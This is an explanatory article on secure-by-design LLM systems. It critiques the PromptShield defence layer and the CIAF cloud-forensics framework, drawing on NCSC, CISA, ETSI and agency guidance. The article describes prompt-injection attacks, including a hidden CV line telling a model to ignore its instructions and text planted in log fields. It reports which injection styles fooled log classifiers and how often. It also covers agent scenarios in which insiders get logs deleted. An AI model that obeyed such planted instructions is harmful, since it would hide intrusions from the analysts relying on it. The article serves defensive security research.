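# Secure-by-design generative AI systems that pair a defence layer with a domain reasoning component

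## What does "secure by design" mean for a generative AI system?

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content in response to a request. Most that work with text are built on a large language model (LLM), which continues text and processes instructions and data as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words). Some LLM systems built for specialised work have two parts. The defence layer checks, rewrites, blocks or constrains what passes through the system. The domain reasoning component, or back end, combines an LLM with the rules, documents or solver of one field, such as medicine or digital forensics. The front end is the part of the defence layer that handles a request before it reaches the back end.

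Suppose an analyst works for a company that rents its servers from a cloud provider, and she suspects a break-in. The provider keeps logs of logins, file accesses and changed settings. She asks the system whether last night's logs show an intrusion. The front end checks that the system is meant to answer her question. The back end fetches the log entries, passes them to the LLM along with the question and some instructions that an expert wrote beforehand, and returns a verdict with reasons.

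*Automating Cloud Security and Forensics Through a Secure-by-Design GenAI Framework* (Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia, 2026) describes a system that pairs a defence layer, PromptShield, with a domain reasoning component, the Cloud Investigation Automation Framework (CIAF). An earlier paper on PromptShield, *A Call to Action for a Secure-by-Design Generative AI Paradigm* (2025), also uses the phrase "secure by design". Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia chiefly mean that validation is built into the input path from the start, rather than applied to the model's answers afterwards. Security agencies and standards bodies use the term much more broadly because of how an LLM handles text.

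### One stream of tokens

When the analyst submits her question, ordinary software joins the expert's instructions, the question and perhaps several thousand log entries into one sequence, called the prompt. The LLM estimates a probability for each possible next token given everything before it, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation. The formula has no term for whether the expert or a stranger wrote a given token. Developers can put markers around a passage to label it as data, and training can make a model more likely to treat it as data, but the markers are also tokens in the same sequence.

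Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions. It exploits the fact that current LLMs enforce no firm boundary between a developer's instructions and untrusted content. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C traces the weakness to developers' habit of joining the two in a single prompt and then treating the model's response as though such a boundary had separated them.

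In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text. The NCSC described this form in August 2023, when Martin R's *Thinking about the security of AI systems* defined prompt injection as a user creating an input that makes the model behave in an unintended way. His example is MathGPT, an application that turned plain-language questions into code for mathematical operations. A security researcher worked out that the application evaluated user-submitted text as code, used this to access the host machine, and extracted a secret key before reporting the flaw.

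In indirect injection, the attacker needs no access to the system, only a way to leave text where the system will later read it. David C describes a recruiting tool that asks an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. A log assistant is exposed to the same attack because logs partly record what outsiders send. For example, a web server commonly logs the browser name that a visitor's software reports, and the visitor can set that name to any string, including instructions to an LLM. An intruder has the best opportunity and the best reason to plant such text. Checking the analyst's question would not catch the attack, because the analyst is honest and the malicious text is in the log.

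### The "inherently confusable" deputy

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A website that pastes a visitor's text into an SQL command may run that text as part of the command. This attack, called SQL injection, emerged in the 1990s. According to David C, it peaked around 2010, and a decade of compromises and leaks then led to better defaults. Parameterised queries fixed the problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the text as a command.

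LLMs have no counterpart to the parameterised query. Researchers train models to prioritise instructions over instruction-like text in the data, mark data as data, and build detectors for injection attempts. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. He instead compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a high-privilege program that a low-privilege attacker manipulates into acting on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so the builder has to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack and accept some remaining risk. If a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool.

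This argument is based on how models work and is not a proof, and David C words it carefully. A model that obeys injected text only once in a million attempts could still be unsafe in practice, because attackers do not choose their attempts at random. They look for the one that works, and there is no limit to the wordings they can try.

Based on this comparison, he advises designers to concentrate more on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary non-LLM code that constrains what the system can do, than on stopping malicious content from reaching the model. They should also assume that an attacker who controls the LLM's input can make it call any tool it has access to, and assess the impact as if the attacker had the tool directly. The NCSC's Martin R had already suggested in 2023 a rules-based system on top of the model that would block damaging actions "even when prompted to do so".

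David C also cites a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an LLM's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. The rule is useful for limiting what the model can do, so an LLM that has just read strangers' text should not hold tools for sending email, changing firewall settings or deleting files. Taken literally, the rule is too strict for the log assistant, which must read the log even though a stranger who can write a line into the log has no right to read it.

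### What the official documents ask for

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives the fullest official account of "secure by design" in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which it published with partner agencies in April 2023 and expanded that October. A product is secure by design if its makers build it in a way that "reasonably protects" against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The makers assess the threats before development starts and include protections in the design. "Secure by default", which CISA treats as part of secure by design, means that the product is safe out of the box, without an extra charge or a long guide to hardening it.

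CISA's three principles concern how companies behave more than how software is structured. Manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, embrace radical transparency and accountability, and build the organisational structure and leadership to achieve these goals. CISA says all three principles apply to AI systems, though some practices may need to change. It also concedes that products made this way will still have vulnerabilities.

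CISA criticises manufacturers who patch one flaw in input handling, only for researchers or attackers to find another path through the code that the patch did not cover. It wants manufacturers to eliminate the whole class of flaw, for example by using parameterised queries or memory-safe programming languages. It says security should be "baked in", not "bolted on", and that the industry needs "more secure products, not more security products". This counts against trying to secure an LLM application by buying a filter and placing it in front. The advice is also hard to follow for prompt injection, because the root cause lies in the LLM itself and, according to David C, there is no fix that eliminates the whole class of flaw, though a builder can still eliminate a class of consequences.

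*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI EN 304 223, 2025) turns the general idea of secure by design into duties specific to AI. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Its thirteen principles cover five phases of a system's life, and each principle is divided into provisions that developers, operators and data custodians "shall" or "should" carry out.

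| Phase | Principles | Examples for the log assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function and performance; 3. Threat evaluation and risk management; 4. Human responsibility | Give the assistant only the permissions its function requires; make its verdicts easy for the analyst to assess |
| Secure development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation of data, models and prompts; 9. Testing and evaluation | Log every change to the expert's instructions; use independent security testers |
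| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with end-users and affected entities | Tell analysts about limitations and likely failures |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitoring | Test again after a major model update, as if the model were new; watch for gradual changes in behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | Delete data and configuration details securely |

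Two provisions bear most directly on architecture. Developers and operators must design systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", and they must limit the AI system's permissions on other systems and data sources to what its function requires. ETSI does not prescribe how a system should withstand an attack. Its introduction names indirect prompt injection as one of the differences between AI and traditional software, but its examples under threat modelling are data poisoning (planting malicious data in a training set), model inversion and membership inference, all of which concern training data. It also acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after the controls are in place. A team could probably satisfy much of the standard with good records, regular tests and an input filter, and only the permissions provision would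 force it to consider what the model can do once an attack gets through.

The newest guidance covers agentic AI, meaning systems in which an LLM plans and takes actions with tools and little human intervention. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to treat AI security as part of ordinary cyber security. They also advise applying established principles such as secure by design and defence in depth (overlapping controls, so that the system stays protected if one fails). In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again listed prompt injection and privilege escalation among the dangers of combining autonomy, tool access and operational privileges.

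One scenario in the joint guidance resembles the log assistant. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow the deletion, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. In another scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and inherits the agent's excessive privileges. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

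The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend validating and sanitising all inputs and adding prompt injection filters, but they claim only that strong input controls "can partially mitigate" many common risks. They also want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval, and any request to delete logs to be held until a human has reviewed it. Their broadest recommendation is to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their definition of an agent may not cover an assistant that answers one question about a fixed set of logs, but it does cover one that chooses its own queries and follows leads across accounts. Using such an agent to investigate a break-in would go against the recommendation, because the task is sensitive.

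### Four principles from 1975

Much of this advice goes back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page in *Principles*, a set of slides for a university course. Four of the eight principles matter most in an LLM pipeline.

Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when misuse is suspected. The log assistant's credential should therefore only allow it to read logs, for one account and one period of time, and should expire when the job ends. The model would then be unable to delete the logs even if it received an injected instruction to do so.

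Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. The agencies' 2026 guidance gives a modern example, in which a system checks an agent's entitlements only once, at start-up, and leaves a stale "allow" that an attacker can use. For the log assistant, mediation has to cover each fetch of log entries and each tool call as well as the analyst's question. These are trust boundaries, points where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted component. Complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is hard to achieve with LLMs. When an LLM that has read both the analyst's question and a stranger's log entry requests a file, no one can tell from the request which of the two prompted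 it. Under Willison and Bista's rule, designers should assume it was the log entry.

Fail-safe defaults mean basing access on permission rather than exclusion. In practice this favours an allowlist, a list of what the system permits with everything else refused, over a list of what it forbids. Faults in an allowlist surface quickly because they tend to block someone, who complains, whereas faults in a list of forbidden things tend to let someone in unnoticed. David C's warning about filters that block known bad phrases applies the same point to language, where an attacker has infinitely many ways to rephrase. The principle also means that when a check crashes or times out, the system should fail closed, refusing the request, rather than fail open and let it through. The drawback is false refusals, in which the defence layer blocks a legitimate request, perhaps from an analyst in the middle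 of an incident.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Errors that open improper access paths do not show up in normal use, so finding them requires line-by-line inspection, which is practical only for a small mechanism. No one can inspect an LLM this way to confirm that it will never obey an instruction in a log entry. The security guarantee should therefore rest on short pieces of conventional code outside the model. The principle also counts against using a second LLM to guard the first, because that adds another mechanism that no one can inspect line by line. The 2026 guidance nonetheless recommends a secondary agent to check new tasks against policy as one layer among several, and it may well help in that role.

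### Structure or behaviour

The official documents don't always separate controls that depend on the model's behaviour from controls that don't. The 2026 guidance recommends that prompts follow a clear instruction hierarchy, which helps as long as the model respects it, and that agents consider how far to trust each data source. It also recommends narrow credentials, which work whatever the model outputs, and a central decision point that authorises each request.

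A reviewer can test any security claim about such a system by assuming that the LLM produces the worst output an attacker could want, then checking whether the claimed property still holds. If it does, the property comes from the system's structure and doesn't depend on the model behaving well. For example, the claim "The assistant cannot delete logs" fails this test if it relies on a prompt instruction never to delete anything. It passes if the cloud provider's access control rejects deletions from the assistant's credential, provided that the access control is configured correctly.

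The test is demanding, but it does not rule out wrong answers. An injected log entry could lead a log assistant with read-only access to report that nothing happened overnight, which hides the intrusion without exceeding any permission. A system's structure can limit its actions far more readily than it can make its answers true, and this is a serious gap for a system that only produces answers.

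A filter in front of the model does not by itself make a system secure by design. If the filter is a trained classifier, the protection depends on the classifier's behaviour as well as the LLM's. A fixed list of forbidden phrases is deterministic, but any hostile input it misses reaches the same confusable LLM, so security still depends on what the model does next. Detection rates can also mislead. If a filter stops 99 per cent of hostile inputs and an attacker makes a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A real attacker would do better by learning from each refusal or studying the filter beforehand. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Saltzer and Schroeder also held that a protection mechanism should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers.

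Some front ends offer a stronger guarantee than a filter does. In template replacement, the front end discards the analyst's wording and sends the LLM a prompt that an expert wrote in advance. The guarantee is structural, because none of her wording reaches the model however she phrased it, but it doesn't cover the rest of the prompt. If the log entries are still included as raw text, the intruder's sentence also reaches the model.

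## How does a published system with both parts work, and what do its tests show?

Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia, two researchers at the University of Arizona, introduced PromptShield and CIAF in separate papers in 2025 and combined them in 2026. PromptShield is the front end and handles the user's text. CIAF is the back end, which prepares log data and prompts an LLM to determine whether a particular attack took place. Both rely on an ontology, a formal list of a field's concepts and their relations that software can query. In this system, the ontology is mostly a library of prompts that experts wrote in advance, organized by type of task.

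### From the user's question to the expert's prompt

The PromptShield ontology has five objects. *A Call to Action for a Secure-by-Design Generative AI Paradigm* defines the User Prompt as the text the user types and the System Prompt as the instructions that set the model's role, tone and limits. Model is a list of the available LLMs, Attributes are the chosen model's adjustable settings, and Function is any extra software the system needs. None of the five objects represents the data the model will analyse, such as log entries.

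The algorithm takes a user prompt and a system prompt as a pair and works through four steps:

1. Software compares the user prompt with a standard prompt in the ontology. If they don't match, it prints "prompt not allowed" and never calls the LLM.
2. If they match, a text classifier decides what type of request this is.
3. The ontology supplies an expert's user prompt and system prompt for that type, and these replace both originals.
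4. The LLM responds to the new pair.

Template replacement is sound in principle as a defence against a hostile user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a related measure, in which the system removes the user's prompt from the context before returning results.

However, the PromptShield paper describes the first step in two different ways. In the pseudocode, PromptShield checks whether the user prompt is equal to a standard prompt, but in the description of the experiment, it detects keywords in the prompt.

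Requiring an exact match makes the front end an allowlist of whole sentences, so neither attackers nor analysts can use their own wording. If the standard prompt is "Do last night's logs show an intrusion?" and an analyst types "Did anyone break in last night?", the system refuses her. Exact matching also makes the classifier in step 2 nearly redundant, because finding the matching sentence already identifies its type. A menu of approved questions would give the same protection with fewer refusals.

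Keyword detection is far less strict and would accept any request that contains, say, "logs" and "intrusion", including one that tells the model to ignore every intrusion in the logs. If step 3 replaces the entire request, that instruction does no direct harm because the software discards it, and the attacker can only influence which template runs. A dishonest insider could still exploit this by wording a request so that the system checks for ransomware when the real problem is a stolen password. The system would then correctly report no ransomware.

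The larger risk is that a developer may keep part of the original prompt instead of replacing all of it. Real questions contain details that a fixed template cannot anticipate, such as an account name or a time range. In the pseudocode, the function that fetches the new prompt receives the original prompt as well as its type, so a developer could easily copy such details across. Under exact matching, an expert would already have approved any copied text, but under keyword matching the "account name" could be a sentence of instructions, so the developer would need a separate check on every copied field. The paper calls PromptShield's handling of prompts deterministic, but PromptShield's security depends on which matching method the developer uses.

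### From the attack's name to a verdict

*Cloud Investigation Automation Framework (CIAF)* (Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia, 2025) describes a system that follows six phases cloud investigators already use. The table compares an investigator's work with the system's.

| Phase | What an investigator does | What happens in CIAF |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification of an event | Notices suspicious activity through monitoring and alerts | The source of the data is located |
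| 2. Identification of evidence | Decides which logs, files or network traffic matter | The source is described |
| 3. Collection of evidence | Acquires the material and preserves its integrity | Someone selects the data and a time range |
| 4. Analysis of evidence | Looks for patterns and reconstructs the sequence of events | The ontology supplies a preparation method and prompts for the attack that the user selected |
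| 5. Interpretation of results | Works out how the attacker got in, who it was and the damage | The prepared data goes into the prompts, and the LLM classifies it |
| 6. Presentation of results | Writes a report, possibly for a court | The LLM's classification is the finding |

CIAF is meant to automate the whole process, but it starts only when the user selects an attack. By then somebody has noticed a problem, chosen the period to examine and formed a hypothesis about what happened. CIAF tests the hypothesis and returns a class, such as "normal" or "ransomware". It does not identify the attacker or how they got in, which are the main tasks of phase 5 in a manual investigation. If an attack is not in the ontology, CIAF cannot test for it until an expert adds it.

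The selection step also limits what PromptShield can contribute. A user who picks "ransomware" from a list supplies no free text for the front end to remove. PromptShield would be useful only if users typed questions and the front end turned them into selections.

The ontology links ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment, to four Windows memory counters. Working Set is the physical memory a process uses, and Working Set - Private is the part it does not share with other processes. Committed Bytes is the virtual memory the system has committed, and Available Bytes is the memory it can allocate immediately.

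CIAF turns these numbers into words before the LLM receives them, because the authors use the LLM as a text classifier. For each column of readings the software calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the readings spread. It then finds how far each reading x lies from the mean:

z = (x − μ) / σ

One passage lists five labels from "very low" to "very high", and another lists seven from "extremely low" to "extremely high". The seven come from the three-sigma rule, under which about 68 per cent of normally distributed readings lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 95 per cent within two and 99.7 per cent within three. Presumably, "normal" covers readings within one standard deviation, and each further standard deviation moves the label up or down one step. If Committed Bytes averages 4 gigabytes with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 5.2 gigabytes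 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean (z = 2.4) and would be labelled "very high".

This scale compares each minute with the whole chosen window, including the attack. If a counter jumps from one constant level to another during an attack that fills a fraction f of the window, the attack readings have z = √((1 − f)/f). An attack lasting 6 minutes out of 30 has z = 2 and stands out. One that fills more than half the window has a z below 1, so its readings would count as "normal". The method therefore depends on an investigator choosing a window that is mostly free of attack, or taking the mean and standard deviation from an earlier period.

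Finally, the LLM receives each row of labels with a system prompt that contains the decision rule. A row counts as ransomware if Available Bytes is "at least Low" and the other three counters are "at least High". Taken literally, "at least Low" includes "normal" and "high", but the authors presumably mean low or lower, since a process that takes up memory leaves less available. Apart from that ambiguity, the rule consists of four checks that ordinary code could perform. The authors report no comparison with such code, so their test cannot show what the LLM adds.

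### The AWS test of PromptShield

The PromptShield experiment used 493 events from Amazon Web Services (AWS) logs. The researchers labelled each event by hand according to its type of error code. They counted unauthorised access and denied exceptions as malicious, and some errors that looked like honest mistakes, such as invalid input, as legitimate. They also dropped columns that were empty, constant or duplicated.

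GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then classified the events under three conditions. The researchers set its temperature to zero, which makes the model favour the most probable token at each step and so reduces random variation. In all three conditions the user prompt was the same request to classify the connection as malicious or legitimate. Only the system prompt changed:

- **Plain.** The model is a helpful assistant that raises an alert when a connection seems malicious.
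- **Injected.** The researchers added two rules to the plain prompt. An event is not malicious if the system allows exceptions, and it is not malicious if the error came from invalid input.
- **PromptShield.** An expert's prompt starts with the plain wording and adds that unauthorised access is malicious, that events with errors are malicious, that errors from invalid input are not, and that events without errors are mostly legitimate.

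The main measure is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). Precision P is the share of events labelled as a class that actually belong to it, and recall R is the share of events in that class that are labelled correctly. A macro average weights the malicious and legitimate classes equally, whatever their sizes.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Injected prompt | PromptShield prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
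| Precision | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

The injected rules made the model label almost every malicious event legitimate. The figures for that condition fit a data set in which about 28 per cent of the events were legitimate and 72 per cent malicious, with the model detecting only about 2 per cent of the malicious ones. On such a set, a program that always answered "malicious" would be right about 72 per cent of the time, not far below the plain prompt's 79 per cent. The macro F1 score is a fairer measure than accuracy here, and the authors also set accuracy aside because the classes are unbalanced.

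The 2026 paper repeats the same figures. In it, Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia describe attacking their own system and conclude that PromptShield was "immune to the prompt injection attack". The earlier paper's list of prompts shows that the attack consisted of the two rules above, which the researchers placed in the system prompt.

### What the score of 0.93 measures

PromptShield replaces the system prompt, so attack text placed there never reaches the model. In the tests, the model received the same expert prompt and the same event with or without the attack, so its scores had to match, apart from any small variation in its output. The design itself makes the system immune to attacks in that position. The 493 classifications measured how well GPT-4o sorts events when it has a better prompt.

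The removal was incomplete. The expert prompt drops the misleading one of the two injected rules but, as the PromptShield paper acknowledges, keeps the one about invalid input. That rule helped the model and matches how the researchers labelled the data.

The expert prompt also comes close to giving the model the answers, because the researchers labelled events by error type and then gave the model rules about which error types are malicious. Since the labels follow the error codes, a short table pairing each code with a label should reproduce nearly all of them without an LLM, but the researchers do not report such a baseline. The rise from 0.76 to 0.93 shows that telling a model how to classify events helps it to classify them, which is useful to know when building a log assistant but isn't evidence of security.

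This attack requires editing the system prompt, which an ordinary user cannot do. Someone who can edit it has already gained access to the application or works on it, and may be able to edit the expert's templates too. The experiment did not test the two usual routes for prompt injection, the user's own text and the data that the system reads. Every condition used the same harmless user prompt, so there is no evidence that the front end refuses a hostile request or accepts an honest request phrased in unfamiliar words.

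The tests did not include an adaptive attack. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, point out that injection detectors and specially trained models often do well on fixed benchmarks and then fail against such attacks. Template replacement has an advantage over both because the software discards the attacker's wording. An adaptive attacker would try to get around the front end, perhaps by steering the choice of template or by planting text in the logs.

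The PromptShield test has two further weaknesses that are common in this field. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) includes both in its list of nine pitfalls in security research with LLMs. The first is prompt sensitivity, where small changes in phrasing produce very different outputs. The test compares a single wording of each prompt, so another plain prompt might have scored well above or below 0.76. The second is model ambiguity. "GPT-4o" has referred to several successive versions, and a reader needs to know the exact one to repeat the experiment. Evertz and colleagues found at least one of the nine pitfalls in every one of 72 peer-reviewed papers from leading conferences, so Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia's paper is not unusual in having such weaknesses.

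Sample size is a smaller worry. If the 493 events are independent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points on an accuracy of 0.79 and about 2 on 0.95. The differences between the three conditions are too large to be chance, but their cause remains unclear.

### The Azure test of CIAF

The researchers tested CIAF on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. They set up a Windows virtual machine and sent its performance readings to a central log store. They then ran a script that encrypted files, to imitate a malicious insider, and noted the time of the attack by hand so they could label the data.

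From about forty kinds of counter, the researchers chose four memory counters with high standard deviations, reasoning that such counters respond most to a change in the machine's behaviour. This is risky because standard deviation depends on the unit of measurement. A counter in bytes can have a standard deviation in the millions, while a counter that runs from 0 to 100 per cent can't have one above 50. Unless the researchers first put the counters on a common scale, their choice may reflect units as much as ransomware. All four chosen counters measure memory in bytes. The researchers left out disk writes, which a program that encrypts files must produce. They also chose the counters from the same recording they used to test the system, which tends to make results look better than they are.

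In the 2026 paper, Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia report about 35 minutes of data, 1,692 instances "per feature and minute", and an F1 score of 0.94 for each class. The model may have made far fewer than 1,692 decisions. The 2025 paper on CIAF has the same 1,692 instances over 30 minutes, but after the software had arranged them into rows, the model had only 30 cases to classify.

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
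|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 minutes | About 35 minutes |
| Instances | 1,692 | 1,692 |
| Classified cases | 24 normal, 6 ransomware | Not broken down by class |
| Ransomware precision | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Ransomware recall | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Macro F1 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

In the 2025 results, the model recognised four of the six ransomware cases and raised no false alarms. With only six cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the recall runs from about 22 to 96 per cent. That interval assumes the cases are independent, but neighbouring minutes of one attack are not. The 2026 figures cannot come from the same 24 normal and 6 ransomware cases, because the later recall figures would then give a ransomware precision of at most about 0.84, not the reported 0.94. The researchers must have used a different set of cases or counted them differently, and the 2026 paper does not explain the change.

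The Azure test covered one script on one machine. The script raised memory use enough for a simple rule to pick out most of the affected minutes. Other software that suddenly uses a lot of memory, such as a backup or a large database job, might produce the same pattern, but the test didn't include any.

The researchers also never ran the two parts in series. They tested PromptShield on prompts about AWS events, and CIAF on Azure counters with no injection attack. The combined system's central claim, that a secured request leads to a sound forensic finding, therefore rests on two separate experiments with different data.

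Neither test measured delay. The authors explain that the framework is for investigation after an incident, where accuracy, interpretability and robustness matter more than system performance. That is reasonable for a report that a court may read months later, but less convincing for real-time incident response, which they also present as a goal. The Azure experiment also didn't test robustness, even though it is one of their own criteria.

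### Hostile text inside the logs

PromptShield's algorithm takes two inputs, the user prompt and the system prompt. Log entries are added to the expert's prompt later, so text that an intruder has planted in a log never passes through PromptShield. The data cleaning in the AWS test would not catch such text either, because the researchers dropped columns that carried little information, regardless of who wrote the contents.

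Attackers can plant such text in error messages as well as in browser names. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that applications commonly copy input that causes a failure into the error message, so any ordinary user can write to the log. He also found that commercial filters that recognised hostile instructions presented alone mostly missed the same instructions inside realistic log entries. One of these filters, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, is unrelated to PromptShield.

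*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) provides the closest evidence of how much damage this text could do to a classifier like the one in the AWS test. Pandey and Bhujang used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, also at temperature zero. They generated synthetic security logs and added an instruction to one field of each malicious entry, such as the requested web address or attempted username. They compared four kinds of attack and four defences across three tasks, with 120 malicious and 80 benign logs in each of the 48 combinations.

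Plain commands to ignore previous instructions never caused the model to classify a malicious entry as benign. A false claim of authority, such as a note that appeared to come from a security administrator, worked on 68 per cent of malicious entries when the prompt had no defence. This fell to 15 per cent, give or take several points, when the researchers labelled the fields and used the system prompt to instruct the model to treat their contents as untrusted data. Adding a keyword filter gave 22 per cent, and restricting the model to a fixed set of answers gave 33 per cent.

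Summaries were more vulnerable. Fake formatting that appeared to end the log and add a benign verdict succeeded in 96 per cent of cases without a defence, and in 38 per cent when the model had to use a fixed output format. In one example, the model described an obvious SQL injection attempt as routine traffic.

These results come from one small model and invented logs, so the percentages won't carry over directly to GPT-4o or newer models. They show that even a carefully written system prompt can leave a model vulnerable to instructions in the data. PromptShield's expert prompt contains no warning about such instructions, so it would probably offer less protection than the prompt that let 15 per cent of these attacks succeed. Telling the model to output only a classification does not help much, because the intruder only needs it to output one wrong word.

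CIAF's Azure data is much harder to exploit this way. The operating system records the counters as numbers, and the software replaces each number with one of five or seven fixed labels, such as "very high". An intruder can push memory use up or down but can't add text to the label.

Jacob and colleagues base a defence on this principle. One model reads untrusted text and can pass only restricted types of data to a second model, which chooses actions. The permitted types are whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer has vetted, none of which can express a new instruction. They tested the design on agents for shopping, scheduling and fixing software bugs, and the success rate of injection attacks fell to zero. CIAF's version is simpler because ordinary arithmetic produces the labels and no LLM has to read the raw data first.

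Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia introduced the labels to suit the LLM and make no security claim for them. But the log assistant's likely attacker is the intruder, not the analyst, so the conversion to labels may improve its security more than PromptShield does.

CIAF has one gap that could let an intruder put text into the LLM's prompt by choosing the name of a malicious program. When CIAF reshapes the data, it turns the names of running processes into column names, which the LLM probably needs to tell which label belongs to which counter. Replacing the process names with numbers, or accepting only known names, would close this route. A safer log pipeline would apply the same rule to every text field.

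A fixed vocabulary also doesn't ensure that the data is true. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading data from their threat model. Ransomware that encrypts files slowly and keeps memory use close to its usual level would produce a series of "normal" labels and a matching verdict, without any injection. The conversion also discards information, so it suits counters far better than error messages or command lines, whose exact wording may be the evidence.

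### An experiment that would separate the effects

In the AWS test, moving from the injected condition to the PromptShield condition both removed the attack and improved the prompt. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of factors, would separate the effects of these two changes. It needs three factors with two settings each: attack or no attack, plain or expert prompt, and front end off or on. With the front end on and the plain prompt, PromptShield would insert the plain prompt as its template.

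Three of the eight macro F1 scores already exist. Four more can be predicted from the design if replacement is complete and the front end accepts the request.

| Attack in the system prompt | Prompt | Front end off | Front end on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Plain | 0.76, measured | 0.76, predicted |
| No | Expert | 0.93, predicted | 0.93, predicted |
| Yes | Plain | 0.24, measured | 0.76, predicted |
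| Yes | Expert | Unknown | 0.93, measured |

The missing score, u, is for an expert prompt with the attack text added and no front end to remove it. With the plain prompt, the front end raises the score under attack from 0.24 to 0.76, a gain of 0.52. With the expert prompt, the gain is 0.93 − u. If clear rules alone kept the score at 0.90, the front end would add only 0.03 for a team that already wrote good prompts. If the injected rules lowered the score to 0.30, the front end would add 0.63. The published results are compatible with either case.

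The four predicted combinations would still be worth running, because an unexpected result in any of them would show that the replacement was incomplete or that the model's output was unstable. But an attack in the system prompt mostly tests something already determined by the design. A better experiment would also place attacks in the user prompt and in the log fields. Turning the front end on or off should make no difference to attacks in the log fields, because PromptShield never handles that text. Running the same attacks on free-text logs and on logs reduced to fixed labels would show how much protection the conversion to words provides.

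The study by Pandey and Bhujang is a good model for much of the design of a new experiment, because it crosses attacks, defences and tasks, includes benign logs and reports margins of error. A new experiment should also include malicious logs without injected text. The study had none, so it cannot show directly how often the model would have made the same mistakes without an injection. The zero rate for plain commands suggests that such mistakes were rare in classification.

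The person who writes the expert prompt should not have seen the test events or their labels. Testing several wordings of each prompt would show how much the result depends on phrasing. Every combination should use the same events, so that the researchers can compare the model's answers one event at a time. A table of error codes and a four-line ransomware rule should run alongside the LLM as baselines.

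The experiment also needs honest requests in many different wordings, to count false refusals. A refused request produces no classification, and leaving it out of the F1 score would inflate the score of a front end that refused every difficult request. The researchers could report the refusal rate separately and add a total score that counts each false refusal as an error. To test the combined system, they would need to send these requests through PromptShield and CIAF in series on the same cloud and record the time each part takes. The tests should also include attackers who know the design, have a fixed number of attempts and can write to the logs.

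## What can a validation front end check, and where does checking fail?

PromptShield's security depends heavily on whether it matches whole sentences or keywords, and other front ends involve similar choices. The table lists six kinds of check, from most to least deterministic.

| Check | What it examines | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Closed menu or allowlist | The user's selection, or a whole request | Whether the list contains it |
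| Schema or grammar | The form of each field or query | Whether the form is a permitted one |
| Cryptographic signature | A prompt or record, with its signature | Whether the holder of a particular key signed exactly this content |
| Lexical rules | Words and character patterns | Whether a forbidden pattern occurs |
| Trained classifier | Features of the text, learned from examples | Whether the attack score reaches a threshold |
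| LLM judge | The text, plus instructions for judging it | Whether a second LLM labels it an attack |

A deterministic check, such as a list of forbidden phrases, can still miss attacks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats input filters as one of five control points in an agent's workflow, along with checks on plans, limits on actions, diagnosis of anomalies and logging. A front end therefore doesn't have to stop every attack by itself, but its builders need to know which attacks it cannot stop.

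### Menus, schemas and grammars

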